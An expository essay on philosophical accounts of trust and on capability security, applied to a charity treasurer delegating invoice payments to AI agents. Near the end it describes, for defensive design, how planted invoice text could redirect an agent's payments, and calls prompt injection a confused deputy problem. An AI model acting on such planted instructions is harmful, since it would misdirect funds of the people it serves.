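Faulkner also sees something self-defeating in Pettit's argument. A trustworthy person returns the money because the truster depended on him. If she thinks he is returning it to win praise, she doesn't think very well of him, so she doesn't quite hold the good opinion he is trying to keep. This is a fair criticism of the argument as an account of trust, but it matters less if she only wants her money back.

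Pettit and Victoria McGeer later developed the idea in *The Empowering Theory of Trust* (2017). In this version, openly relying on a person can both give him a motive and make him better at responding to someone's dependence on him, much as a teenager may become more responsible after his parents leave him in charge of the house. Trust is then partly a way of producing the trustworthiness the truster hopes for. This would not reassure someone who needs to know today whether a stranger will return £200, but it may be a good reason to start a new employee on small jobs that matter.

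### A stake, a memory and a future

Hardin's account can apply to any kind of trustee that has an interest in keeping the relationship going. The repeated game shows what having such an interest involves.

The trustee needs a stake, something it gains from the relationship that the truster can withhold. The threat to end the relationship does not deter a trustee that has no stake in it. In the game, the stake is £200 a round. A bookkeeper's stake is his salary and perhaps his employer's good opinion. An AI agent may have no stake of its own, though the company that sells it presumably wants to keep its customers.

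The truster also has to remember what happened. If she forgot each round, the trustee could take £400 every time. The trustee has to remember too, at least well enough to know whom he is dealing with and what he stands to lose. Harm that the truster never notices has the same effect as harm she forgets. Suppose the trustee can pass off cheating as bad luck, and the truster sees through this with probability q. Staying honest is then in his interest only if d(1 + q) is at least 1, where d is his discount factor. If d is 0.9, he will stay honest if she catches about one case of cheating in nine. If d is 0.6, she has to catch two in three. Baier had no rule for how often to check on a trustee, and the formula doesn't provide one for real life, because nobody knows d. But it does suggest that a truster can check less often when the trustee has more to gain from future dealings.

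Finally, the trustee must have a continuing relationship with the truster, with no known end. Hardin acknowledged that most people have only a limited number of such relationships. For dealings with other people, he pointed to substitutes, such as a neighbour who vouches for a plumber or a professional body that tests its members' competence. These can make it reasonable to rely on someone without trusting them in Hardin's sense.

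## Views that put commitment, or the person, before the task

Baier and Hardin disagreed about which motive a truster counts on. The philosopher Katherine Hawley thought that trust didn't require any particular motive. In her view, people can trust you to do what you have committed to doing, and you are trustworthy if you do it, whether out of kindness, pride or fear of embarrassment. Other philosophers objected that all three had started from what someone is trusted with, when trust in the person comes first.

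### Relying on a commitment

Hawley, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, imagines a colleague who is bad at judging quantities and always brings too much lunch to work. You plan to eat her leftovers, so you are relying on her. If she eats it all one day, you go hungry, but she owes you no apology. In a second version, the two of you enjoy eating together regularly, she describes what she will bring tomorrow, and you say how much you are looking forward to it. If she then brings nothing, you could reasonably feel betrayed, because she has more or less committed herself, even though her record of bringing food may be no better than before.

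Hawley based two definitions on cases like this, and D'Cruz quotes them from her 2014 article. You trust someone with a task if you think she has a commitment to do it and you rely on her to keep that commitment. You distrust her if you think she has the commitment but don't rely on her to keep it. The definitions leave room for two other states, in which you don't think she has a commitment at all.

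| | You rely on her | You don't rely on her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You believe she has a commitment** | Trust: the planned lunch | Distrust: you bring a sandwich in case she forgets |
| **You don't believe she has one** | Mere reliance: the leftovers | Neither: champagne next Friday |

Hawley also gives the example of her colleagues buying her champagne. She doesn't rely on them to do so next Friday, but it would be wrong, and perhaps offensive, to say that she distrusts them about it. If they surprise her with a bottle, she needn't apologise for having doubted them.

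People can therefore be wrong to trust someone even when that person isn't untrustworthy. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2015), Hawley imagines trusting a colleague to remind her when a meeting is, and feeling cross when the colleague doesn't. The fault is her own, because the colleague had no obligation to remind her. In *How To Be Trustworthy* (2020), she adds that unwanted trust can be a burden. Going along with it can distort people's priorities, and if they resist, others may unfairly think them untrustworthy. Such mistakes are harder to correct when the person making them has more power.

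This would change how people delegate. A manager who hands someone a file and says "I'm trusting you with this" has stated a scope, but the other person hasn't accepted it, though sometimes they have done so in a general way by taking the job. Hawley's chapter *Trustworthiness* calls these meta-commitments, meaning commitments to take on further commitments. Even so, a trustee needs to be able to refuse a task that is beyond them. Hawley's examples of untrustworthy people include a nice person who can't say no, takes on too much, and then misses deadlines or does careless work, and someone who overestimates his own skill.

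Hawley defined trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments, so a person could be trustworthy by promising almost nothing. She saw this as a vice, and was incredibly annoyed by people who only ever offer to *try* to meet a deadline. Someone delegating work needs a trustee who will take on a fair amount and say early what they can't do. If six of the charity's 40 invoices are illegible scans, the treasurer is better off with an agent that reports this at the start than with one that accepts all 40 and guesses. Whether an agent's "yes" is a commitment, or whether its developer's published rules might supply one, is a separate question. According to *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023), Hawley was sceptical even about trusting groups of people, because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance didn't apply to them.

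Her account easily explains how a patient can trust a good surgeon who is a bad driver. The surgeon has a commitment to operate carefully, and the patient relies on her to meet it. She has made no commitment to drive the patient home, and if she offers, the patient can say no and still trust her with the operation.

In one of D'Cruz's harder cases, your nephew, who has just qualified as a lawyer, begs to represent you in a difficult trial. You are sure of his commitment but turn him down because he is inexperienced. The definition seems to imply that you distrust him, which sounds too harsh unless he ought to have known his own limits. I think the example uses "commitment" in two senses, since the nephew is very keen but has only offered to take on an obligation.

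A financier who has bought insurance against other people's defaults is more of a problem. He believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay, doesn't rely on them to do so, and hopes they won't. Yet it seems odd to say he distrusts them. D'Cruz suggests that distrust may be essentially defensive, a response to someone as a threat.

### Reliable people who don't seem trustworthy

If motives don't matter, it is hard to see why anyone would think trustworthiness is more than reliability. *'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'* (Kelsall, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with the example of a false friend. John tells Charlie a secret, and Charlie promises to keep it. Charlie doesn't like John, and keeps the secret only because John is rich and well connected. On Hawley's account, Charlie is trustworthy because he meets his commitment. Kelsall notes that Hardin's account can't rule him out either,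 presumably because Charlie has an interest in keeping the relationship going.

Kelsall's other example comes from *Dracula*. Renfield serves the Count out of fear and a desire for immortality, motives so strong that nothing could make him stop trying to obey. Van Helsing will nearly always stand by his friends, but under the right circumstances someone might persuade him to abandon them. If we listed tasks and estimated how likely each man was to attempt what he had been told to do, Renfield would score higher on every one. Yet most people would call Van Helsing more trustworthy. A purely task-relative account is based only on these likelihoods, so it seems to leave something out.

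Baier would say that Hawley's account leaves out goodwill. Kelsall replies on Hawley's behalf that whenever we trust someone *to* do something, we also trust them *as* something, such as a friend or a colleague. On this view, that relationship determines whether the motive matters. John trusted Charlie, as a friend, to keep a secret, and friends are supposed to care about each other. John would have no grounds for complaint if a solicitor kept the same secret purely for her fee.

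The reply is convincing about Charlie, though part of what is wrong with him is ordinary unreliability, since he would presumably start talking if John lost his money. A motive, unlike a record of kept secrets, is evidence of how someone will behave in conditions that haven't come up yet. The Renfield case seems to show that motives matter even when reliability isn't in doubt, but only because Kelsall stipulates that Renfield's fear, unlike real fear, can never fail.

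Anyone delegating a task could follow Kelsall in naming the role as well as the job. Someone asked to look over the accounts as an auditor can't ignore a strange payment to the chairman's wife, whereas a proofreader can.

### Being ready to feel betrayed

Richard Holton looked for the missing element in the truster's attitude. In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), he described a drama class in which the others spin you round with your eyes closed and you then let yourself fall, relying on them to catch you. You can decide to trust them even if you aren't certain they will catch you. Holton thought that trusting them meant relying on them from what he called the participant stance, in which we treat others as people whose conduct can make us grateful or resentful. You would feel betrayed if they let you drop, but not if you fell on a mattress that turned out to be too thin.

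In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman groups Holton with philosophers who hold that a truster's expectation is normative as well as predictive. The truster expects the classmates to catch her as a teacher expects pupils to be quiet, not only as a forecaster expects rain. This explains why the confidence trickster doesn't trust his victim, since he has no normative expectation of her.

But people can be ready to feel betrayed without good reason. Hawley was cross with the colleague who didn't remind her about the meeting, though she says she shouldn't have been. Holton's stance describes what trusting is like, but we need something else, such as a commitment, to determine when the resentment is fair. Similarly, a user may feel betrayed by an AI agent, but the feeling isn't evidence that the agent owed them anything.

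The stance does affect what happens after a failure. If a bookkeeper misses a payment, his employer will want an explanation and perhaps an apology, and how he responds may affect whether she keeps him on. If she was merely relying on accounting software, she will want someone to fix or replace it.

The patient might feel betrayed if the surgeon operated while drunk, and would not expect to be in her car at all. Holton's account allows for this because the patient relies on the surgeon only for the operation. But the stance is an attitude towards the surgeon as a person, which raises the question of whether trust has to be about a task.

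### Whether trust in the person comes first

Holton later argued, with Jacopo Domenicucci, that "A trusts B" is the basic form and that trust in particular tasks derives from it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compared trust to love and friendship. Hardly anyone thinks that Antony's love for Cleopatra is really a three-place relation, in which he loves her *for* something. A defender of the three-place form can reply that trust isn't like love, because we often trust people with particular things, such as a plumber with a boiler, but rarely love them in that way.

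Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, goes further and argues that the most basic form of trust is just "A is trusting", an attitude towards people in general. He points out that if I trust you, there must be something I would trust you to do, but I can trust you to do one thing without trusting you more generally. We also can't replace "I trust you" with a list of tasks, since no particular task has to be on it. He adds that infants can have confidence in their mothers long before they can think about what their mothers have undertaken to do. Trust in a person may therefore come first in a child's life, but it doesn't follow that an adult's trust in a surgeon is built from it.

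Some trust disappears when you spell it out. If you tell your partner that you trust them not to have an affair, you reveal that the possibility has crossed your mind. Faulkner quotes Bernard Williams's remark that a stranger who promises not to murder someone is unlikely to reassure them. Karen Jones similarly objected that three-place analyses leave out what she called "basal trust", which terror often undermines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*.

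Faulkner also thinks the three-place form misrepresents distrust. In his view, if you stop presuming that your mechanic's quote is honest, you become distrustful rather than neutral. D'Cruz answers that this describes what happens when trust breaks down, and someone may never have had an opinion to begin with. Even losing trust can leave a person neutral. If you discover that someone with an excellent record had no feasible option but to be reliable, his record is no longer evidence that you should trust him, but you haven't learned anything bad about him.

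Faulkner accepts that there is always a limit to what we will trust someone to do, so he could say that the patient trusts the surgeon as a person and doubts only her driving. That works when the surgeon is well-meaning, but less well for a patient who thinks her surgeon is vain and dishonest about money but is happy to have him operate. A defender of two-place trust would probably have to call this mere reliance, although the patient may be ready to feel betrayed if the surgeon is careless.

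D'Cruz himself argues in *Trust within Limits* (2018) that the basic form of trust is "A trusts B in domain D". I find this the most natural description of the surgeon case. Her patient trusts her not only to make a particular cut but also to choose the approach, notice bleeding and stop if something looks wrong, and this trust doesn't extend to driving on motorways. The domain form also suits distrust, because someone can distrust a doctor for being generally inattentive without predicting any specific mistake.

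Someone who puts the person first would choose a trustee and then work out the tasks, as people do with a business partner they have known for twenty years. This requires a view of the trustee's character, which a user is unlikely to have of an AI agent. The two-place view is still a useful warning about lists of instructions, because a new employee who is told in writing not to steal the stamps may reasonably take offence.

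Faulkner's most important case for delegation involves a man who needs a friend's car to carry out a plan he is set on. The friend sees that the plan can do no good and refuses to lend him the car. The man thinks she has let him down, but Faulkner says that refusing was the trustworthy thing to do, so trustworthiness can't mean doing whatever one is trusted to do. Hawley could answer that the friend had never committed herself to lending the car. The case would be harder if she had promised.

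### Trust that is disappointed but not betrayed

Hinchman has an account of promises like that. He keeps a three-place form but changes it to "A does something through trust in B". The truster is now the one who acts, by believing what someone tells her, following their advice, or making plans around their promise. She may do no more than rest assured, as when you stop thinking about a picnic because a friend has promised to organise it.

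In Hinchman's main example, Ben has promised to harvest the crops of two friends, Albert and Andrew, while they are away. Before he can start, locusts attack his farm and Albert's, which is next door. Ben spends the time fighting them off and harvests nothing. He owes Andrew an apology, because Andrew's farm is some way off and gained nothing from Ben's fight against the locusts. But harvesting Albert's crops among the locusts would have damaged them more than leaving them in the field, so Ben owes Albert only an explanation. He didn't do what Albert trusted him to do, but he was still faithful to the promise, so he disappointed Albert's trust without betraying it.

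Hinchman argues that Albert doesn't have to plan for the chance that Ben would harvest no matter what happened, because the two share an understanding of what the promise is for. Albert would have to plan for it if trust were fundamentally trust *to harvest*. The same understanding determines which surprises excuse someone from a promise. Someone who has promised to grill meat at a picnic is excused by a thunderstorm but not by a guest arriving in a bow tie, even if both were equally unexpected.

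Someone can also betray your trust while giving you what you wanted. An adviser does this if she tells you the truth by a lucky guess, because she took no care over whether it was true.

Hinchman's explanation is that an assurance gives the truster a different kind of reason than a track record does. When we merely rely on someone, we typically go by evidence that they are reliable, but we can accept their word without such evidence, as long as we would stop relying on them if we found evidence against them. Their assurance gives us a good reason only if they are in fact trustworthy. This resembles Baier's weaker standard for reasonable trust and has the same drawback when much is at stake.

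It does respect scope. A patient may agree to an operation because they trust the surgeon's advice, yet decline a ride from her even if she says she is a good driver.

Another difficulty is that Ben had a strong interest in concluding that the promise no longer required him to harvest, since the locusts were eating his crops as well as Albert's. Hinchman stipulates that Ben was right, but Albert, who was travelling, would have had to take his word for it or inspect the fields when he got home. Any trustee who is allowed to decide that a task has lost its point can also decide this mistakenly, or when it suits them.

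A person delegating a task should state its purpose and ask the trustee to explain any departure from the task. Suppose one of the charity's 40 invoices duplicates a bill it paid last month. Paying it would follow the treasurer's instruction but defeat its purpose, so the agent should leave it unpaid and tell her why. But someone might also plant a false claim in an invoice that circumstances have changed and the money should go to a different account. The treasurer can allow for both cases by letting the agent withhold a payment because of a change in circumstances, but never redirect one for that reason.

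## Capability security and authority limited to named objects

Security engineers would rather set up the treasurer's payment software so that her agent cannot send money to a new account than rely on telling the agent not to.

Security engineers also use the word "trusted" in a way that surprises most people. A trusted component is one whose failure could break the security policy (the rules about who may do what), whereas a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. A night guard with the keys to the vault is trusted in this sense even if the bank manager thinks he is a thief. Baier's definition of trust combined vulnerability with confidence in someone's goodwill, and the security term keeps only the vulnerability. Engineers therefore try to need as little trust as possible. Taking away the guard's keys reduces what the bank could lose, even though it doesn't make him more honest.

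### Two ways to store a permission

Suppose three programs work with the charity's files.

| | Invoices | Supplier register | Payment log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Invoice reader** | read | none | none |
| **Payment program** | read | read | write |
| **Backup program** | read | read | read |

An access-control list stores one column of this table. The supplier register's list, for example, names the payment program and the backup program, and the operating system checks it whenever a program tries to open the register. A capability system stores the rows instead, so each program holds its own capabilities. The invoice reader has just one, for reading invoices. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" which proves that whoever presents it may use the object it names.

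Access-control lists usually grant permissions to people's accounts, so any program that a person starts can do whatever that person can. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file, but on an ordinary computer it could also search the player's email for information to sell.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) treats the equivalence of access-control lists and capabilities as one of three myths about capabilities. Many computer scientists concluded that the two systems were equivalent because the table's rows and columns contain the same entries. But the table shows only who may do what at a single moment, not how the entries change or how a program indicates which file it means. With access-control lists, a program refers to a file by name, and anyone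 can type a name. A capability both identifies a file and permits its use, so a program can't ask for a file it has no permission to use. Lists also need someone to keep them up to date, which is hard if the entries change every minute. A capability system can easily give each running copy of a program its own permissions.

Miller and Shapiro show the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. In "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the copying program receives two names and has to open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the system opens both files first and gives the program two open connections, which are all it needs. Existing systems still let cat use the rest of the user's authority, but they could remove that authority without affecting the copy.

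Miller and colleagues use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a building with no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone entitled to enter. This is convenient, but someone could persuade an entitled person to walk through the wrong door.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about this problem. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

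Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write debugging information to a file the customer named. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. Hardy and his colleagues modified it to collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used, and to save them in a SYSX file called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX.

The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging information. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to files in SYSX, found that it could, and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records.

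Hardy explains why having the compiler check the file name wouldn't have worked. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse everything in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler. Refusing only BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

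The compiler's code for writing debugging information was correct until Hardy's colleagues gave the compiler a new permission for a different purpose. To find the mistake beforehand, someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote to a file.

Tymshare's first fix was a command that let a program "switch hats", choosing whether to act with its own authority or the customer's. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the customer's authority, and the request to open BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the command didn't cover authority over things other than files. The rules for opening a file had also become so complicated that, the last time Hardy wrote them out, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

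With capabilities, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer would have supplied another for the debugging file. The compiler would have used the first to save statistics and the second to write debugging information. A customer without a capability for BILL could not have supplied one, and typing the file's name would not have given the compiler access to it.

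### Whose purpose a permission serves

The compiler was a deputy for two parties. Tymshare relied on it to record statistics, and the customer relied on it to produce debugging information. These tasks had separate limits, but the operating system pooled the permissions for both. It could check that the compiler was allowed to write to BILL, but not for whom the compiler was writing.

Separate capabilities preserve this information, because a program that receives one capability from Tymshare and another from a customer can record where each came from and what it is for. Miller and colleagues compare this to labelling each key as soon as you receive it. The labels matter because a program that tries all its capabilities in turn is easy to misuse, just as a caretaker who tries every key on his ring can let a visitor into the wrong room.

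Philosophers also care about whose purpose a permission serves. Baier, for example, wanted a babysitter with the judgment to know that looking after the child didn't include painting the nursery. Hardy's solution doesn't require the compiler to have such judgment, but somebody has to know which permission belongs to which job before the work starts.

### How a program gets a capability

In the most common kind of capability system, the object-capability model, a program consists of many small parts called objects. Each object can send messages only to objects it holds a reference to, and the reference is the capability. Writers on the subject give the objects human names, so suppose Bob is a printing program and Carol is a document.

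Miller, in *Robust Composition* (his 2006 thesis), lists four ways in which Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol:

- Bob had the reference when the system started.
- Bob created Carol.
- Another object, Alice, already had a reference to Carol and gave it to Bob when creating him.
- Alice had references to both Bob and Carol, and sent Bob a message containing the reference to Carol.

Miller sums up these rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins two groups of objects, nothing inside either group can create one. Someone checking the system can therefore follow the references to work out how far a permission could spread, without predicting what each program will do.

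Contrary to a myth about capability systems, they can stop permissions from spreading, because Alice can't give Bob anything if she has no reference to him. Miller and Shapiro compare a confined program to a pocket calculator from a manufacturer you don't trust. The calculator may get a sum wrong, but you can safely enter your salary because the device has no wires or radio through which to send it to anyone.

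The myth had a serious argument behind it. In 1984, W. E. Boebert imagined a system with secret and public files, in which a program cleared for secrets could read both kinds but write only to secret ones. A program without clearance could save its permission to edit a public file as text in that file. The cleared program could then read the permission and use it to copy secrets into the file. Miller and colleagues accept that this attack works where a capability is a string of characters that anyone can copy. But most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so a program can't write one into a text file.

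An AI agent's password or access code is a string, so if it is in the text that the language model reads, the model can repeat it in an email. It is safer to keep the password or code in the software around the model and have the model send its requests to that software.

### Passing on less, and taking it back

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege, every program and user should have only the privileges they need for the job. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to investigate if something goes wrong.

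Miller thinks the rule is ambiguous, because a program can have effects that it has no permission to cause directly. Suppose Bob can't write to a file, but Alice can, and she writes whatever Bob asks her to. In Miller's terms, Bob lacks permission to write to the file but has the authority to do so. Similarly, ordinary users on a Unix system can't edit the password file, but they can run a program that changes their own password in it. That program could delete the whole file, but it doesn't let users do that.

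The charity's reading agent has no permission to pay anyone. But if the paying agent sends money to whatever account the reading agent reports, the reading agent effectively decides where the money goes. A treasurer who checked only the list of permissions would miss this.

Attenuation means passing on less authority than one holds. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) gives the example of a programmer who wants to share a stored number, which must always be even, with code she doesn't trust. She gives that code a reference to a small object that can report the number but not change it, rather than a reference to the number itself. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) describes similar objects that open a single folder, work only at certain times, or stop working after one use.

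An intermediate object also makes it possible to revoke the access a capability gives, contrary to the myth that nobody can take a capability back. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol for a week. She creates a forwarder that passes messages to Carol, and keeps a switch that turns it off. She gives Bob a reference to the forwarder, which he uses as if it were Carol. After a week, she switches the forwarder off, and his messages no longer get through. If Bob has shared his reference with others, theirs stops working too. The myth is true in the narrow sense that Bob still has the capability Alice gave him, but it is now useless.

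David Redell described this method in 1974, but later writers still claimed that revocation was impossible. Miller and Shapiro note that the method works only if Carol doesn't give her clients a direct reference to herself, since Bob could use it to bypass the forwarder. Revocation also can't undo what Bob did during the week, which matters a great deal if he was sending money.

### Who is responsible for a delegated act

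A capability, like cash or a cinema ticket, works for whoever holds it. This worries people who want to know who has access to a file. Habitat Chronicles argues that access-control lists don't tell them either, because people share passwords. The lists really show whom to hold responsible. An assistant who needs to see the boss's calendar often gets the boss's password, and with it access to personnel files and perhaps the company's bank account. The log then records everything the assistant does under the boss's name.

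Ordinary capability systems didn't show even that. In *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007), Miller, Donnelley and Karp call this the one criticism that nobody had refuted, and propose a design called Horton to address it.

Suppose Carol runs a wiki, Alice can edit one of its pages, and Alice wants Bob to edit it too. If she gives Bob her own connection, Carol will blame her for his edits. Under Horton, Alice's software requests a separate connection for Bob from Carol's software, which creates one, labels it with Bob's name, and returns it in a sealed package that only Bob's software can open. Alice's software forwards the package to Bob's along with her request. Bob's software opens it, confirms that the connection came from Carol, and labels its own end with her name.

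The seal prevents Alice from using the new connection herself and letting Carol blame Bob. The check on where the connection came from prevents Alice from giving Bob a fake page and letting him blame Carol. If Bob vandalises the wiki, Carol can cut him off without affecting Alice. Before blaming him, though, she needs some reason to think that "Bob" isn't Alice under another name, and Horton can't provide one.

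Horton shows that a system can record delegated responsibility without returning to access-control lists. This responsibility is fairly thin, consisting of a name in a log and a connection that someone can shut off. Baier's truster wants to know whether the surgeon was unlucky or careless, and a log will show only which surgeon operated. But a record of who acted is still useful. If the treasurer gives an agent her own bank login, the bank's records won't distinguish its payments from hers.

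### What capabilities do not prevent

Hardy's customer named the file he wanted the compiler to overwrite. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that capabilities stop attacks of this kind but not some others.

Rajani and colleagues first defined a program as safe from confused deputy attacks if at least one of two conditions holds for every file the attacker wants to change. Either the file ends up with the same contents whatever the attacker does, or the attacker could have written those contents there without the program's help. They then designed a very small programming language and ran it under different security rules, including access-control lists and capabilities. They also confirmed that the two aren't equivalent. An access-control list lets a program hold and pass on a reference that it isn't allowed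 to use, while their capability rules stop it from obtaining the reference at all.

In three of their examples, capabilities don't stop the attack. In the first, the deputy copies a number from a file that the attacker can edit into a file that the attacker can't. In the second, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected file, depending on a yes-or-no setting that the attacker controls. In the third, a powerful capability is already stored somewhere the attacker can reach when the program starts, and the deputy picks it up and uses it to write a value that the attacker chose. In all three, the deputy properly holds the capability it uses, but the attacker influences how the deputy uses it.

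Rajani and colleagues also proved that capabilities would prevent every such attack if the deputy never held a capability for anything the attacker wanted to change. They admit that this restriction, which keeps the deputy from acting on anything valuable, makes the language useless for almost any practical purpose.

Their alternative is to track where each value came from and stop the deputy from writing a value to a protected file if an untrusted source affected that value. A simple version tracks values as the program copies them. A fuller version also tracks how untrusted values affect the program's choices. The table shows how each method handles their four attacks.

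| What the attacker does | Access-control lists | Capabilities | Tracking copied values | Tracking all influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names the file to overwrite | succeeds | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Supplies the value that the deputy copies | succeeds | succeeds | blocked | blocked |
| Controls which value the deputy chooses | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | blocked |
| Exploits a capability left within reach | succeeds | succeeds | blocked | blocked |

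Full tracking slows programs down and blocks some harmless ones. It also can't apply everywhere, because some outside influence is legitimate. For example, a customer's bill should depend on the size of the program he submits. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark parts of the deputy as endorsed, which exempts them from the check. The charity would also need a similar exemption, since the amount it pays a supplier has to depend on the supplier's invoice.

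The confused deputy problem is harder to prevent in AI agents. A programmer can write a compiler that always uses the capability for STAT when it saves statistics, but nobody can guarantee that a language model will use each of two capabilities only for its purpose, because planted text may affect which one it uses. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported David C's view that prompt injection is best seen as a confused deputy problem, but one to which the traditional fixes don't apply. In his post for the NCSC, he calls language models "inherently confusable" and says that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The limits he recommends would be enforced by ordinary software outside the model, an approach that researchers have begun to test on AI agents.

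Capabilities are still useful because they limit the damage in that worst case. An attacker who takes complete control of an agent gets only the capabilities the agent holds.

### The treasurer's grant

The treasurer can now write down what she is giving each agent.

| Capability | Holder | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the 40 invoices | Both agents | These documents only |
| Pay a listed supplier's registered account | Paying agent | £1,500 to each supplier, £20,000 in all, for 48 hours |
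| Stop all payments | Treasurer | None |
| Change the supplier register | Treasurer | Not passed on to any agent |

Most banks don't offer capabilities like these, so the charity would need a small program between the paying agent and the bank. This program would hold the bank login, which the agent would never see. To make a payment, the agent would select a supplier from the list and enter an amount and an invoice number. The program would look up the account number in the register, check the limits and send the money. It would work like Alice's forwarder, with a running total and a clock, and the treasurer would control the switch.

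The agent has nowhere to enter an account number, so if an invoice has unfamiliar bank details, the agent can tell the treasurer about them but can't send money to that account. If the supplier has changed banks, a payment would go to the old account, so the agent should hold the invoice until the treasurer has checked.

The £1,500 limit applies to each supplier for the whole 48 hours, so a dishonest supplier on the list can get at most £1,500. If the limit applied to each payment, that supplier could trick the agent into paying it thirteen times, for a total of £19,500. The overall limit is £20,000. Strict least privilege would set it at the invoices' total of £18,000, but the extra £2,000 is there so that a corrected invoice doesn't hold up the rest.

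The agent still decides which invoices to pay first or hold back, and it can make mistakes that the program won't catch, such as paying the same bill twice or paying £540 on an invoice for £450. A supplier who inflates an invoice is supplying a value for the deputy to copy, which is the second attack in the table of attacks. The capabilities keep the loss small, but the treasurer still needs some reason to think the agent reads invoices correctly.

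The charity still has trusted components, in the security sense. One is the payment program, though it is short enough for a competent person to read in full, unlike a language model. Another is the supplier register. Anyone who can change an entry there can redirect the next payment without breaking any limits, so a fraudster's best move may be to phone the treasurer, pose as a supplier and ask her to update the account number.

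## What can justify relying on an AI agent

The treasurer's reason for relying on the paying agent might lie in the agent itself, the company that sells it, or the agent's record and training. The reasons that would justify relying on it differ from one account of trust to another.

| Possible ground | Which account it would satisfy |
| --- | --- |
| The agent has goodwill towards her | Baier's |
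| The agent gains from continuing to work for her | Hardin's |
| The agent has a commitment to do the job, and keeps its commitments | Hawley's |
| The company gains from keeping her as a customer | Hardin's, with the company as trustee |
| The agent has done well on similar tasks | None alone, but enough for reliance |
| She knows how the company trained it | None alone, but possible evidence for the others |
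| Limits make failure cheap | Capability security, which tries to need little trust |

### Whether people can trust an AI agent

Most philosophers of trust would say that a person can rely on an AI agent but not trust it. Viehoff (2023) points out in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* that, on the best-known accounts, trust requires reliance plus something that only an advanced agent could have, such as goodwill or a commitment. On these accounts, someone who says they trust their phone's battery is either speaking loosely or treating the battery as a person. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports the blunter view that talk of trusting AI is a category mistake, because genuine trust is possible only between people.

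The usual argument for this is that a machine has no responsibilities and so can't betray anyone, just as an alarm clock doesn't betray the owner it makes late. Sceptics add that a thing without a will can't have goodwill. In *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Chen (2021) replies that people are now so vulnerable to AI systems that "mere reliance" no longer seems a good description of the relationship, and that these systems have aims derived from the people who design and use them. Neither reply is very convincing. As Chen admits, people are vulnerable to tornadoes too, and don't resent them. If an agent's aims come from its designer, that seems a reason to resent the designer rather than the agent.

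In *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, Nickel (2017) defends a broader concept that leaves the truster's motives open. In one example, Francesca gives George $20, which he can turn into $80, because she guesses that he thinks she is his enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. Most philosophers would say that she doesn't trust him. Nickel replies that trust should help explain how cooperation begins, and that it often begins like this. When the French explorer La Salle landed at an Illinois settlement with armed men, the two sides showed each other peace pipes and were soon eating together, though neither had much reason to believe in the other's goodwill. A concept of trust that excludes this case can't explain how they came to cooperate.

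This allows a truster to have almost any motive, but Nickel's examples still have people as trustees. Viehoff describes three later accounts that don't require this:

- Nickel's own 2022 account says that we trust a medical AI system when we give it discretion over something valuable and expect it to serve its purpose, as it ought to. If it fails, the blame goes to its designer.
- Andrea Ferrario and colleagues say that simple trust is being willing to rely on something without seeking further information about whether it can do the job.
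- C. Thi Nguyen says that trust is relying on something with an unquestioning attitude, so that a climber can trust a rope.

The last two accounts describe familiar states of mind, but they are poor advice for a treasurer. Under either account, someone who stops checking would count as trusting, whether she stops because she has good evidence or because she is tired. Nickel's 2022 account is more useful because it separates the agent, which has the discretion, from the designer, who is responsible for how the agent performs.

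Viehoff also makes a good point about distrust. If AI agents are the wrong kind of thing to trust, they are presumably the wrong kind of thing to distrust, and a user who thinks an agent is dangerous loses a natural way to say so. Still, the dispute is mostly about what to call the treasurer's attitude and whom she may blame, and it doesn't affect how likely the agent is to pay the right account.

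### Needing help is not evidence

A charity with no volunteers has a strong reason to hand its invoices to an agent, but the lack of volunteers doesn't make the agent more accurate. Hieronymi (2008) argues more generally in *The Reasons of Trust* that trust can be useful, or even required of a parent or friend, but that this is no reason to think a particular person will do a particular thing. Only reasons that bear on the person's trustworthiness in the matter can support that belief.

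Suppose a friend has agreed to meet you for dinner, then you hear that all her other friends are celebrating at her favourite restaurant that evening. You doubt she will come, but you go anyway, and she turns up. If you tell her you doubted her, she may be hurt, even though you did what a trusting person would have done. Hieronymi calls going despite your doubts "entrusting", and says it falls short of full trust. In her view, the more you need reasons such as "it would be good for our friendship" to make you go, the less you trust your friend.

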